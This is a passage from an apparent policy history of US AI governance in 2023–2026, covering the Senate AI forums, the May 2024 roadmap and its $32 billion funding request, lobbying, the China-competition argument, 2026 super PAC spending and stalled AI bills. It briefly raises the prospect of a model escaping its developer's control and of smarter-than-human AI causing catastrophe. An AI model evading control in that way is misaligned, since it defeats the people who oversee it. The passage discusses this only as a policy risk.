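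Young's account of the forums, three months after they ended, is the best evidence that delay was part of their purpose, at least for him. He told Casado that the forums had helped "keep certain colleagues honest" when they might otherwise have moved aggressively toward regulation. He said his colleagues had come to accept that regulation should have a light touch, and he favored "sort of a wait-and-see approach". He thought that a few doomsday scenarios might be real and that the country should hedge against them, but only after studying them much better. Young was speaking to investors and may have stressed what they wanted to hear. Schumer expressed no wish to delay in his own speeches.

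No licensing law was ready for the forums to delay. Blumenthal and Hawley had a one-page framework but no bill, and no committee had scheduled a vote on one. But the forums gave senators a reason to wait for the working group's conclusions while public concern about AI was new. Afterward, the two Republican hosts, whose party's votes any law would need, emphasized investment and caution about new rules.

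## The Senate roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed only one funding figure, at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense, and left nearly every decision about regulation to the Senate's committees.

### Advice to the committees

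The roadmap has no legal force. It is not a bill, the Senate did not vote on it, and committee chairs were free to ignore it. In it, the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, offered "areas of consensus" that they thought deserved bipartisan consideration "in the 118th Congress and beyond". Rumman Chowdhury, an AI expert who had briefed the group, said in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024), "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document."

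The group had ruled out a comprehensive law before it published its roadmap. In early May, Schumer said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). When asked the week before publication whether Congress would pass a big AI regulatory bill, Young said, "Not in the really near term" (The Washington Times, 2024).

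The policy text has eight parts, which cover the topics of the second to ninth forums in order, with "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" seventh and national security last. Innovation comes first partly because it had been the first specialized topic in the autumn, but it also gets more than four pages, while safeguarding gets less than two. The last ten pages are an appendix on the forum participants.

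The senators list the December forum on "doomsday scenarios" as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", a title that could cover almost any harm. The roadmap's introduction ends its list of dangers with "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". Roll Call reported that the document made no mention of extinction risks, which is accurate only in that the word "extinction" does not appear.

### $32 billion a year

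The senators took their $32 billion figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent panel led by Eric Schmidt that reported in 2021. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) started from the roughly $1 billion that federal agencies had spent on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020. The commission proposed doubling that sum five times, once a year, to reach $32 billion in 2026. It thus derived the target from a rate of growth, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The commission also wanted a new National Technology Foundation, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year, to handle part of the money, but the senators left the foundation out of their roadmap.

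Actual spending was about a tenth of the target. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on computing and networking, counted $3.1 billion for AI in fiscal 2023 and just under $3 billion enacted for 2024. About $1.9 billion of the 2023 total went to research mainly about AI. The rest was the AI share of research in other fields, such as robotics and data analysis.

Congress had capped spending for 2024 and 2025, which left little room for an increase in the regular budget (Ambrose, 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*). Money that Congress designates as emergency spending does not count against such caps, so the senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency language to fill the gap, about $29 billion a year at 2024 levels. Schumer had helped to secure emergency money for the chip industry in 2022 and evidently hoped to do the same for AI.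 But both chambers still had to approve the money, and conservative Republicans were pressing Speaker Johnson to cut spending (Bloomberg News, 2024, *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China*).

Public accounts differed even on the size of the request. The roadmap calls for at least $32 billion per year. Schumer spoke of "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding" in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, which sounds like a single payment. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) reported the sum as spread over three years. An appropriations bill would have had to set the amount and the period it covered.

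Defense spending would be in addition to the non-defense money. The roadmap gave no figure for it, but Schumer told reporters it would be "probably about as large as the non-defense". The commission had asked for much less, $8 billion a year for defense AI research by 2025, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. Schumer's estimate may have included spending other than research.

The shopping list was long. It included a national computing resource for AI researchers, prize competitions, chip design, programs from the 2022 chips law that Congress had never fully funded, and repairs to NIST's buildings. It also contained the roadmap's most concrete proposals on catastrophic risk:

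- money for the AI Safety Institute and for NIST's work on testing AI
- testbeds and model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons
- work by several departments to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse
- safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens.

In the same sentence as the last of these, the senators also supported "further advancements in AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis", so they were asking for both more of the capability and protection from it.

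The 118th Congress did not pass the emergency appropriation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress held research funding for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, at the previous year's level through a continuing resolution, a law that extends existing budgets. The figures in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement to the President’s FY* (2026) add up to about $3.1 billion for AI research outside the Defense Department in 2024 and an estimated $3.3 billion in 2025. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* notes that the commission's schedule had called for $16 billion in 2025.

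Trump's budget request was about $2.2 billion for 2026, the year in which spending was supposed to reach $32 billion. Congress gave the five research agencies that the Congressional Research Service examined more than he requested, but nothing on the scale the senators had proposed.

The shortfall affected safety as well as innovation. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, so companies hardly needed federal money to build stronger models. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued that public money matters most for research that brings individual companies little short-term return, such as interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their answers.

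### "Safeguarding Against AI Risks"

The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". Compliance would be voluntary, and the industry would presumably write the standards. If the standards did not cover pathogens, a model that could help to make one would still meet them.

In the second recommendation, the senators asked committees to consider basing rules on an AI system's capabilities. Forum participants had proposed basing them either on technical measures, such as the computing power behind a model, or on how people use it. The senators wanted a capabilities-based regime to protect trade secrets, leave room for innovation, follow the latest research and change regularly. In a later item, they added that it should account for short-, medium- and long-term risks.

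For catastrophic risk, regulation based on capabilities is better than the approaches in the Thune-Klobuchar bill and the Romney framework, both of which would have missed a small model that helps an amateur make a weapon. But it depends on measuring capabilities, a difficulty Amodei had raised. The senators recognized this problem and suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" for the time being where tests fall short. Those metrics could include computing power, which would make it a criterion again. The senators did not say which capabilities matter, who would check them or what would happen to a model that had them.

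Four further items deal with testing and information:

- Committees should support better and more standardized testing, including red-teaming, isolated test environments, auditing standards, payments to people who find flaws, and physical and cyber security. They should consider using federal purchasing for this.
- They should investigate what follows from different ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open-source.
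- They should develop a framework for deciding when the law ought to require pre-deployment evaluation.
- They should explore whether AI needs an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Other industries already use such centers to exchange warnings about threats. This one would connect AI companies with the government and help to monitor risks.

Federal purchasing offered the most direct way to create a binding rule, because the government can make tests a condition of its own contracts without regulating anyone else. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators wrote that the government "must ensure" appropriate testing of the AI it buys. But such tests would normally check whether a product suits an agency, and a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government.

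Only the final item in this part directly asks committees to develop legislation, and that legislation would promote research on risks. The senators proposed no license, regulator or penalty for frontier models. The Romney framework had reached them only a month earlier, perhaps too late to influence the nearly finished text.

### What went under national security

The roadmap discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in its national security section. The senators observed that experts do not agree on a definition of AGI or on a threshold for achieving it. They encouraged committees to define it better, assess how likely it is and how great the risks would be, and then develop a policy framework. Omaar had suggested a similar approach at the eighth forum, whereas Bourgon had wanted a licensing office.

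The senators said that AI could increase the risk from biological weapons. They asked committees to consider the recommendations of two expert commissions, including those on keeping adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-enhanced weapons program. They also asked for a framework to determine "when, or if" to place export controls on powerful AI systems, and for a study of whether the Commerce Department needs new powers, such as authority over security mechanisms built into advanced chips.

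The roadmap's most drastic idea was for committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Their example was Restricted Data, the Energy Department's category for information about nuclear weapons. Classification would restrict a developer more than most licenses, because a company could hardly offer a classified model to the public. But the senators asked only for a framework and did not explain how classification would work for a product that private engineers had built.

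Because these items were placed under national security, the danger in them is mostly that a foreign government or another adversary acquires American technology, and the remedies are secrecy, export controls and intelligence. Amodei's warning about biological attacks was broader, because some of the attackers could be ordinary customers in the United States. Export controls also would not help if a model escaped its developer's control.

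### The verbs

The senators chose the verb in each recommendation with some care, and it indicates fairly well how far they had agreed. The table sorts the recommendations most relevant to catastrophic risk.

| What the senators asked for | Recommendations | Part of the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | AI Safety Institute and NIST testing; nuclear agency testbeds; assessment of AI-enhanced weapons threats; safeguards against dangerous pathogens | Innovation |
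| Develop legislation | Research on the risks of AI capabilities | Safeguarding |
| Develop a framework | When to require pre-deployment evaluation | Safeguarding |
| Develop a framework | AGI; export controls on powerful systems; classification of powerful systems | National security |
| Support | Testing methods, auditing and security standards | Safeguarding |
| Consider | A risk regime based on capabilities | Safeguarding |
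| Consider | Expert recommendations on biological weapons; legislation to strengthen monitoring of AGI work abroad | National security |
| Explore or investigate | Information-sharing center; open and closed release | Safeguarding |
| Explore or investigate | New export control powers | National security |
| Encourage companies | Test systems and hold back those below industry standards | Safeguarding |

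In these recommendations, the senators did not ask any committee to write a duty for developers of frontier models into law. They were firmer where they agreed, supporting "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and telling committees to develop legislation against AI-generated child abuse material. They also named the bill Congress should pass for the national research resource and asked for the funding to go with it.

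### From a recommendation to a legal duty

Pre-deployment evaluation is the nearest the senators came to a rule for frontier models. They asked committees to "develop an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement" of this kind. Before a company had to test anything, the following would still have to happen:

1. A committee decides that the task belongs to it. The senators addressed "the relevant committees" without naming any.
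2. The committee, or someone it appoints, writes the framework.
3. Members agree that the circumstances it describes have arrived or soon will.
4. A senator introduces a bill that specifies which models to test, for which dangers and by whom.
5. The committee approves the bill in markup.
6. The Senate passes it.
7. The House passes the same text.
8. The president signs it.
9. An agency obtains money, writes the test standards and sets a date for compliance.

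The senators asked for the first two of these nine steps. Even after all nine, a company might only have to run the tests and report the results, unless the law also let someone stop the release.

Any bill has to go through steps five to eight, so it is fairer to judge the roadmap on the earlier steps. Blumenthal and Hawley had already decided in September 2023 that pre-release testing should be a condition of a license, which put them past step three. Amodei had told the Senate that restraints needed to be in place by 2025 or 2026. The roadmap was published with seven and a half months of the Congress left, and it called for further study of whether to require tests.

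There was a reasonable case for developing a framework first while the tests were immature, and a good one could have produced a better bill than a one-page list of aims. But the senators set no deadline and assigned the work to no one, so each committee could easily leave it to another.

### The responses

Most civil society groups disliked the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 responses from experts and organizations. Several respondents objected to the roadmap's noncommittal verbs. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to "consider" or "explore". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had taken part in the second forum, thought Congress needed to act on the risks it had acknowledged after a year of work. Spencer Overton, a law professor,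 counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix.

On May 20, the privacy organization EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates released a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). The report, written by 13 groups, accused Schumer of spending a year on closed meetings when he could have held public hearings and marked up bills. It put the industry's share of forum participants at 41%, which matches Miller's count for the first six forums. It also objected to spending $32 billion of public money without any commitment to regulate. Woodrow Hartzog, who had warned Blumenthal's subcommittee about half measures, signed the report.

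The complaint about missing commitments was largely right, although the senators did endorse a privacy law, which some of the other critics welcomed. The senators also asked for data on data centers' energy use and for efforts to limit demand, mainly to keep costs down and American companies competitive. The claim that they had entirely left out AI's effects on the environment was therefore too strong.

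The shadow report lists eleven demands, on racial justice, immigration, accountability, labor, privacy, competition, consumers, democracy, industrial policy, poverty and climate change. None is about engineered pathogens or loss of control, so the most vocal supporters of binding rules wanted them mostly for other harms. But the two camps agreed that companies should demonstrate that their products are safe before releasing them. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which helped to write the shadow report, wanted this, and Bengio had asked the senators for it in December, with far more dangerous systems in mind.

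None of the 20 responses came from an organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk, though Miller and Hendrix could not include every statement, and safety groups may well have responded elsewhere. One respondent, Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, addressed the subject directly and thought the senators had gone too far. He objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", especially the possible export controls and nuclear-style secrecy. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with harmful technology, told Roll Call that he hoped committees would give liability the attention it deserved. The senators had asked the committees only to consider whether new standards were necessary.

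Technology companies and their trade groups were pleased with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive promised to help "bring this roadmap to life", and the software association BSA praised its focus on innovation. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, another industry group, welcomed the absence of "AI scaremongering" and of calls for a single federal AI agency. TechNet, a network of technology executives, applauded the proposed funding for the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*. The institute was a public testing body with no power over companies.

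### Consensus first

The four senators told Jalonick that they had sometimes disagreed about how best to proceed but thought consensus was imperative. Schumer answered those who wanted more by saying that laws had to be bipartisan and that the committees would write them. He said on the Senate floor that compromise was better than "getting nothing done" and that he hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year. He also planned to meet Johnson to involve the House.

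Schumer was right that any AI law would need Republican votes, but waiting for consensus only partly explains how little the senators asked of the committees. On the day the roadmap was published, the Senate Rules Committee was marking up three bills on AI in elections. Klobuchar, its chair, was a sponsor of the legislation, and Schumer went to the session to support it. A committee could move quickly when its chair and the majority leader both wanted a bill, but Schumer showed no comparable interest in one on frontier models.

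### Was it "innovation-first"?

"Centered on innovation" is a fair description of the roadmap's priorities. The senators put innovation in the title, gave it the most space and attached the only sum of money to it. Their proposals on innovation were also the most specific, naming agencies, accounts and bills. They left open whether developers would face new duties later.

The label is less fair if it means that the senators ignored safety or opposed regulation. They wanted to enforce existing laws where they apply to AI and to fill gaps in those laws, with requirements for high-risk uses "if necessary" and case by case. This is sectoral regulation, close to what IBM had asked for in May 2023. Schumer counted protections as a kind of innovation. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, credited the senators with treating privacy, safety and the removal of bias as good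 for innovation, though he also demanded binding limits on companies.

The roadmap offered more on catastrophic risk than the shadow report did, but most of it was research and preparation. Schumer did not emphasize catastrophic risk when he presented the roadmap to the Senate. He named bias, job displacement and invasion of privacy as risks, and warned that AI could discredit elections. He did not mention deadly pathogens or machines that surpass the smartest humans, the two dangers he had asked about when he opened the eighth forum.

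## Lobbying and the argument from competition with China

The number of organizations that reported lobbying on AI roughly quadrupled, from fewer than 160 in 2022 to 648 in 2024. Most were businesses or their trade associations. Many had nothing to do with frontier models, so the totals are a poor guide to the pressure on any particular bill. Opponents of new requirements also argued that strict rules would help China.

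### What the disclosure forms contain

Organizations that lobby the federal government file quarterly forms listing the subjects they raised and the money they spent. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, searches these forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". OpenSecrets found 460 organizations this way in 2023, up more than 190% in a year, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reports 648 for 2024. That is a rise of about 41%, although the article put it at 141%.

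Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* used a wider search that included driverless cars and facial recognition, and counted 566 clients in 2023, up from 272 in 2022. Its headline figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists counts each person once per client; the number of individuals was 2,136. About 85% of the lobbyists worked for corporations or corporate-aligned trade groups, but technology companies accounted for only a fifth. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists (81), followed by the tax software company Intuit (64). Microsoft had 60.

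Nearly all of these lobbyists contacted Congress. The number who also reported lobbying the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when Biden signed his executive order. Companies lobbied the White House more as it began to write rules.

Spending on AI lobbying is harder to measure, because an organization reports one total for everything it lobbies on. OpenSecrets calculated that the groups that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on all issues that year, only part of it on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. If both estimates run to the end of 2025, lobbyists earned about $170 million from AI work during the two years of the 118th Congress.

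Among individual companies, Meta spent the most on lobbying in 2024, at $24.2 million, followed by Amazon and Google, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Much of the industry's lobbying that year was about children's online safety, privacy and patents. Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* puts Microsoft's spending from 2023 onward at nearly $20 million, but says the share for AI is hard to determine. That share is also hard to determine for Andreessen Horowitz, because the firm invests in and lobbies on both AI and cryptocurrency.

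Companies that build frontier models and do little else spent far less on lobbying. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere together spent $2.71 million in 2024, up from $610,000 in 2023. OpenAI accounted for $1.76 million of the 2024 total and Anthropic for $720,000. Together, the three companies spent about a ninth as much as Meta.

The forms also omit what the lobbyist asked for, which is the most important fact about any lobbying contact. One entry in the database of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, lists the Blumenthal-Hawley framework along with a bill on labeling AI content and "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". A lobbyist could write that entry whether they supported or opposed the framework. The forms don't cover sworn testimony, op-eds or gifts to think tanks either, and a chief executive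 who spends only a small part of their time talking to senators does not have to register.

### Public support and positions on bills

Most of the AI bills that companies openly supported offered them something. Microsoft, OpenAI and others supported the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data, and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would create a federal center for AI research and testing. Startups also wanted the CREATE AI Act, and Engine, a group that lobbies for them, was still pressing for it that December in its *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024).

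Neither bill would have let the government stop a model's release, so a company could support both whether it wanted licensing or hoped Congress would do nothing more. There is little evidence of where Microsoft and OpenAI stood on licensing itself. Smith endorsed it under oath, but Congress had no licensing bill on which either company had to take a position, and the disclosure forms cannot show whether either one pushed for licensing in private, dropped the idea or worked against it.

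In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans against mass-casualty harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules. Anthropic, after getting some of the amendments it requested, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI's argument was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal license, but he reversed his position in May 2025. By then the company had objected to both a state safety law and a federal license.

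In Congress, the industry's lobbyists mostly offered to educate members about the technology. ABC News reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered this campaign a success, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. This approach probably did help companies, since staff members who learn about AI from a developer tend to see the technology's problems as the developer does. But lobbyists have a reason to claim credit for inaction, and most bills stall in Congress anyway.

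### The safety organizations

Groups worried about catastrophic risk also lobbied. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, had a separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Center for AI Policy asked for binding rules on frontier models but accepted that companies should have "a seat at the table" and could help keep rules from imposing needless burdens.

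The safety groups had far fewer lobbyists than business did, but some had substantial funding. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth more than $600 million. The groups had no product to sell, so they did not have a developer's conflict of interest. But they depended on a few very rich donors who already shared their view of the danger, and Congress had reason to ask how much of the groups' agreement with one another came from having the same funders.

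In October 2023, Politico reported on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the summary of Politico's findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022.

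Some critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, and he described the industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

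Horizon says it exists because Congress lacks people who understand new technology. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* described a program that trains specialists, most of them in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find placements of one or two years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to recommend Horizon to donors, says that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service. Supporters offer this as proof of the program's value, though a critic could also cite it to show lasting influence.

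Stretton's objection is sound as a general rule. An aide paid by an interested party, whether a company or a charity, should at least disclose it. The suggestion that Open Philanthropy worked covertly is weaker, because Horizon publishes a list of its fellows and the *Chronicle* named Horizon's funder. It is unknown whether the fellows changed any bill. If they did push Congress toward licensing, they had little success, because the Senate roadmap did not propose it.

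There is better evidence of influence on the executive branch. Jason Matheny heads the research organization RAND and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Washington Examiner reported that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. Biden signed his order on AI that month.

### Civil rights and labor groups

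By Public Citizen's count, 45 of the 50 clients with the most AI lobbyists in 2023 represented corporate interests. The other five were two large hospitals, the AFL-CIO, the retirees' organization AARP, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights discrimination by landlords and lenders. Unions accounted for 79 of the roughly 3,400 AI lobbyists, or about 2%.

These groups wanted binding rules at least as much as the safety organizations did, but for harms that were already affecting their members, such as biased tenant screening and employers' use of AI to monitor staff. Some of their allies thought talk of extinction was a distraction that suited the companies. The worry had some basis, because senators have limited time and a hearing on runaway AI takes time that could go to housing. But distraction doesn't fully explain why Congress neglected discrimination, since by the time of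 the roadmap it had imposed no new duties on developers for catastrophic risk either. Both camps had an interest in independent audits and a well-funded regulator, but they seldom lobbied together in 2023 and 2024.

### The argument from China

Stated in full, the argument that safety duties would help China has four premises:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
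2. China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it.
3. Safety duties would slow American developers appreciably.
4. Chinese developers would not slow down to match.

The first two premises are enough to justify public spending on research, controls on exports of advanced chips, and better protection of American models against theft. They do not count against safety duties. The case against those duties also depends on the last two premises and on a judgment that losing some of the lead is worse than the risk the duties would reduce.

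Some requirements would slow developers more than others. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, though no law required this, so a review of up to 90 days, as in the Romney bill, might have added little delay if it ran alongside the company's own tests. The developer could also keep working on its next model during a review before release. A regulator that could refuse a license indefinitely, or that had too few staff to answer applications, would put developers at a real disadvantage.

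The fourth premise is also weaker than it sounds. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessments take Chinese companies time, although they deal largely with political content and so are not evidence that China was guarding against engineered pathogens.

The value of a lead over China also depends on how secure and how dangerous the models are. A model that a foreign spy service can steal gives little advantage, which is a reason to impose security duties on its developer. An engineered pandemic would cross borders regardless of which country's software had helped to start it. If Bourgon was right that smarter-than-human AI would most likely kill everyone, building it first would be worth nothing. Someone who shares Ng's estimate of one in ten million will reasonably give the race much more weight.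 Much of the disagreement over China is therefore about how dangerous the models are, which evidence about Beijing cannot settle.

Members and witnesses cited competition with China both for and against regulating AI. Amodei wanted to protect America's lead so that the country could adopt strict rules without falling behind, Blumenthal and Hawley paired export controls with licensing, and Romney's group put "American Dominance" in the title of its bill on extreme risks. Casado cited the rivalry to argue against heavy regulation.

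Amodei's version of the argument is also incomplete, because a national lead gives a company time for safety work only if the company uses it for that, and American developers were racing one another as well as China. Export controls do not address the race among American developers, but a rule binding all of them would. The case for combining such a rule with export controls is therefore stronger than the case for export controls alone.

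Competition with China produced much more agreement in Congress on spending and export controls than on duties for AI developers. Spending and export controls placed little burden on American model developers, so members who disagreed about the danger could support both. By January 2025, Axios expected debates over the legal liability of online platforms to give way to debates over winning a global technology race.

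### The case for restraint

A person can accept the danger and still support restraint, because the case for restraint depends on what Congress knew in 2023 and how hard it would have been to correct a mistake.

Evidence about AI was arriving quickly, and the tests that any license would depend on were immature. A federal statute is slow to change because amending it is as hard as passing it. If Congress had chosen the wrong threshold or test, developers might have been bound by it for a decade. Economists say that waiting has option value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming.

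Requiring approval early can also delay useful medical or educational tools. This harm is easy to overlook because the people who would have benefited rarely know it and do not testify. Existing law already covered fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical products, whether or not they involved AI.

Even Amodei and Bourgon thought the most serious dangers would come from future systems, and no company was known to have a model above the Romney bill's threshold when the Congress ended. A licensing office that opened in 2024 might have spent its first year reviewing models it had no reason to stop.

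A simple calculation with invented figures shows where this reasoning fails. Suppose that safety duties would cost the economy $10 billion a year, and that the catastrophe in question would do $10 trillion of damage. The duties would then pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly probability of that catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. A skeptic therefore needs to be confident either that the risk is very low or that the duties would barely reduce it. Immature tests are a good reason to doubt that the duties would help, but a poor reason to believe the risk is very low, since tests that can't measure a danger can't rule it out.

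Waiting to regulate is useful only if someone uses the time to learn and can then act before the harm occurs. A new office needs staff, standards and at least a year to design its tests, so Congress would have had to start well before dangerous models appeared. The argument for restraint therefore weighs against licensing in 2023, but it also supports spending generously on measurement, requiring developers to report what they find, and deciding in advance which test results would trigger a rule. Congress never passed the emergency funding that the four senators wanted, part of which was for testing. Given the evidence in 2023, Congress could reasonably decline to license frontier models, but it should not have neglected the tests it needed to judge when to reconsider.

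Companies could still face strict rules if Congress did not act. Engine warned in December 2024 that if Congress passed none of the widely supported AI bills, state lawmakers would feel justified in writing their own laws, and that startups would find many state laws harder to comply with than one federal law.

### Election money in 2025 and 2026

Lobbying kept growing after the 118th Congress ended. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice its total for all of 2024, and OpenAI spent $1 million.

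The larger change was in elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign if it does not coordinate with the candidate. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. This kind of spending therefore cannot explain what Congress did in 2023 and 2024. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward allies and punish critics. Rival networks soon followed. The table draws mainly on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

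| Network | Main backers | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman (at least $25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive House and Senate races it had picked |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
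| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed in the general election lost |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, who used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. They spent most of it before November, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Gage, using a different tracker, put the total on November 6 at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules. The committees' post-election reports were due on December 3, so the totals may still change. The better-known figure of $250 million, in White (2026), *How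 crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

Donors gave much more than the super PACs spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors by September. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), yet it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. One affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to White's newsletter Citation Needed, so outsiders cannot fully trace the money. The safety side also used a nonprofit. Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending its gifts on elections, Sledge reported, although such gifts can free other donors'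 money for campaigns.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped write New York's law on frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. They took more than 40 House seats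 from Republicans, and Gage cautioned that the effect of the money is therefore hard to separate from the party's general success.

Voters were often angry about local issues rather than the future of humanity. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Sledge linked the backlash to the data centers and the threat to jobs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future said its effort would last several elections and that it was looking to 2028.

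## How the AI bills of 2023 and 2024 stalled

Members of the 118th Congress drafted more than 120 bills on AI, according to Dowdall's article for the National Association of Counties, *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*. No committee voted on a bill that would have let the government keep a frontier model off the market because of its test results. The bills that came closest to passing were milder. One of them would have written the AI Safety Institute into law without any power over companies, and it also failed.

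Most of these bills had to go through the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired it, and Ted Cruz was its senior Republican.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Purpose | Committee vote | Floor action | Last vehicle tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young | Put the AI Safety Institute into law | Senate Commerce, July 31, 2024: voice vote | None | Defense act | Died; sponsors reintroduced it in February 2026 |
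| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | Obernolte, Lieu | Put the institute into law under a new name | House Science, September 11, 2024: voice vote | None | Defense act | Died |
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714 and H.R. 5077) | Heinrich, Young; Eshoo in the House | Establish a national computing and data resource for AI researchers | Senate Commerce, July 31, 2024: 19–7; House Science, September 11, 2024: voice vote | None | Defense act | Died |
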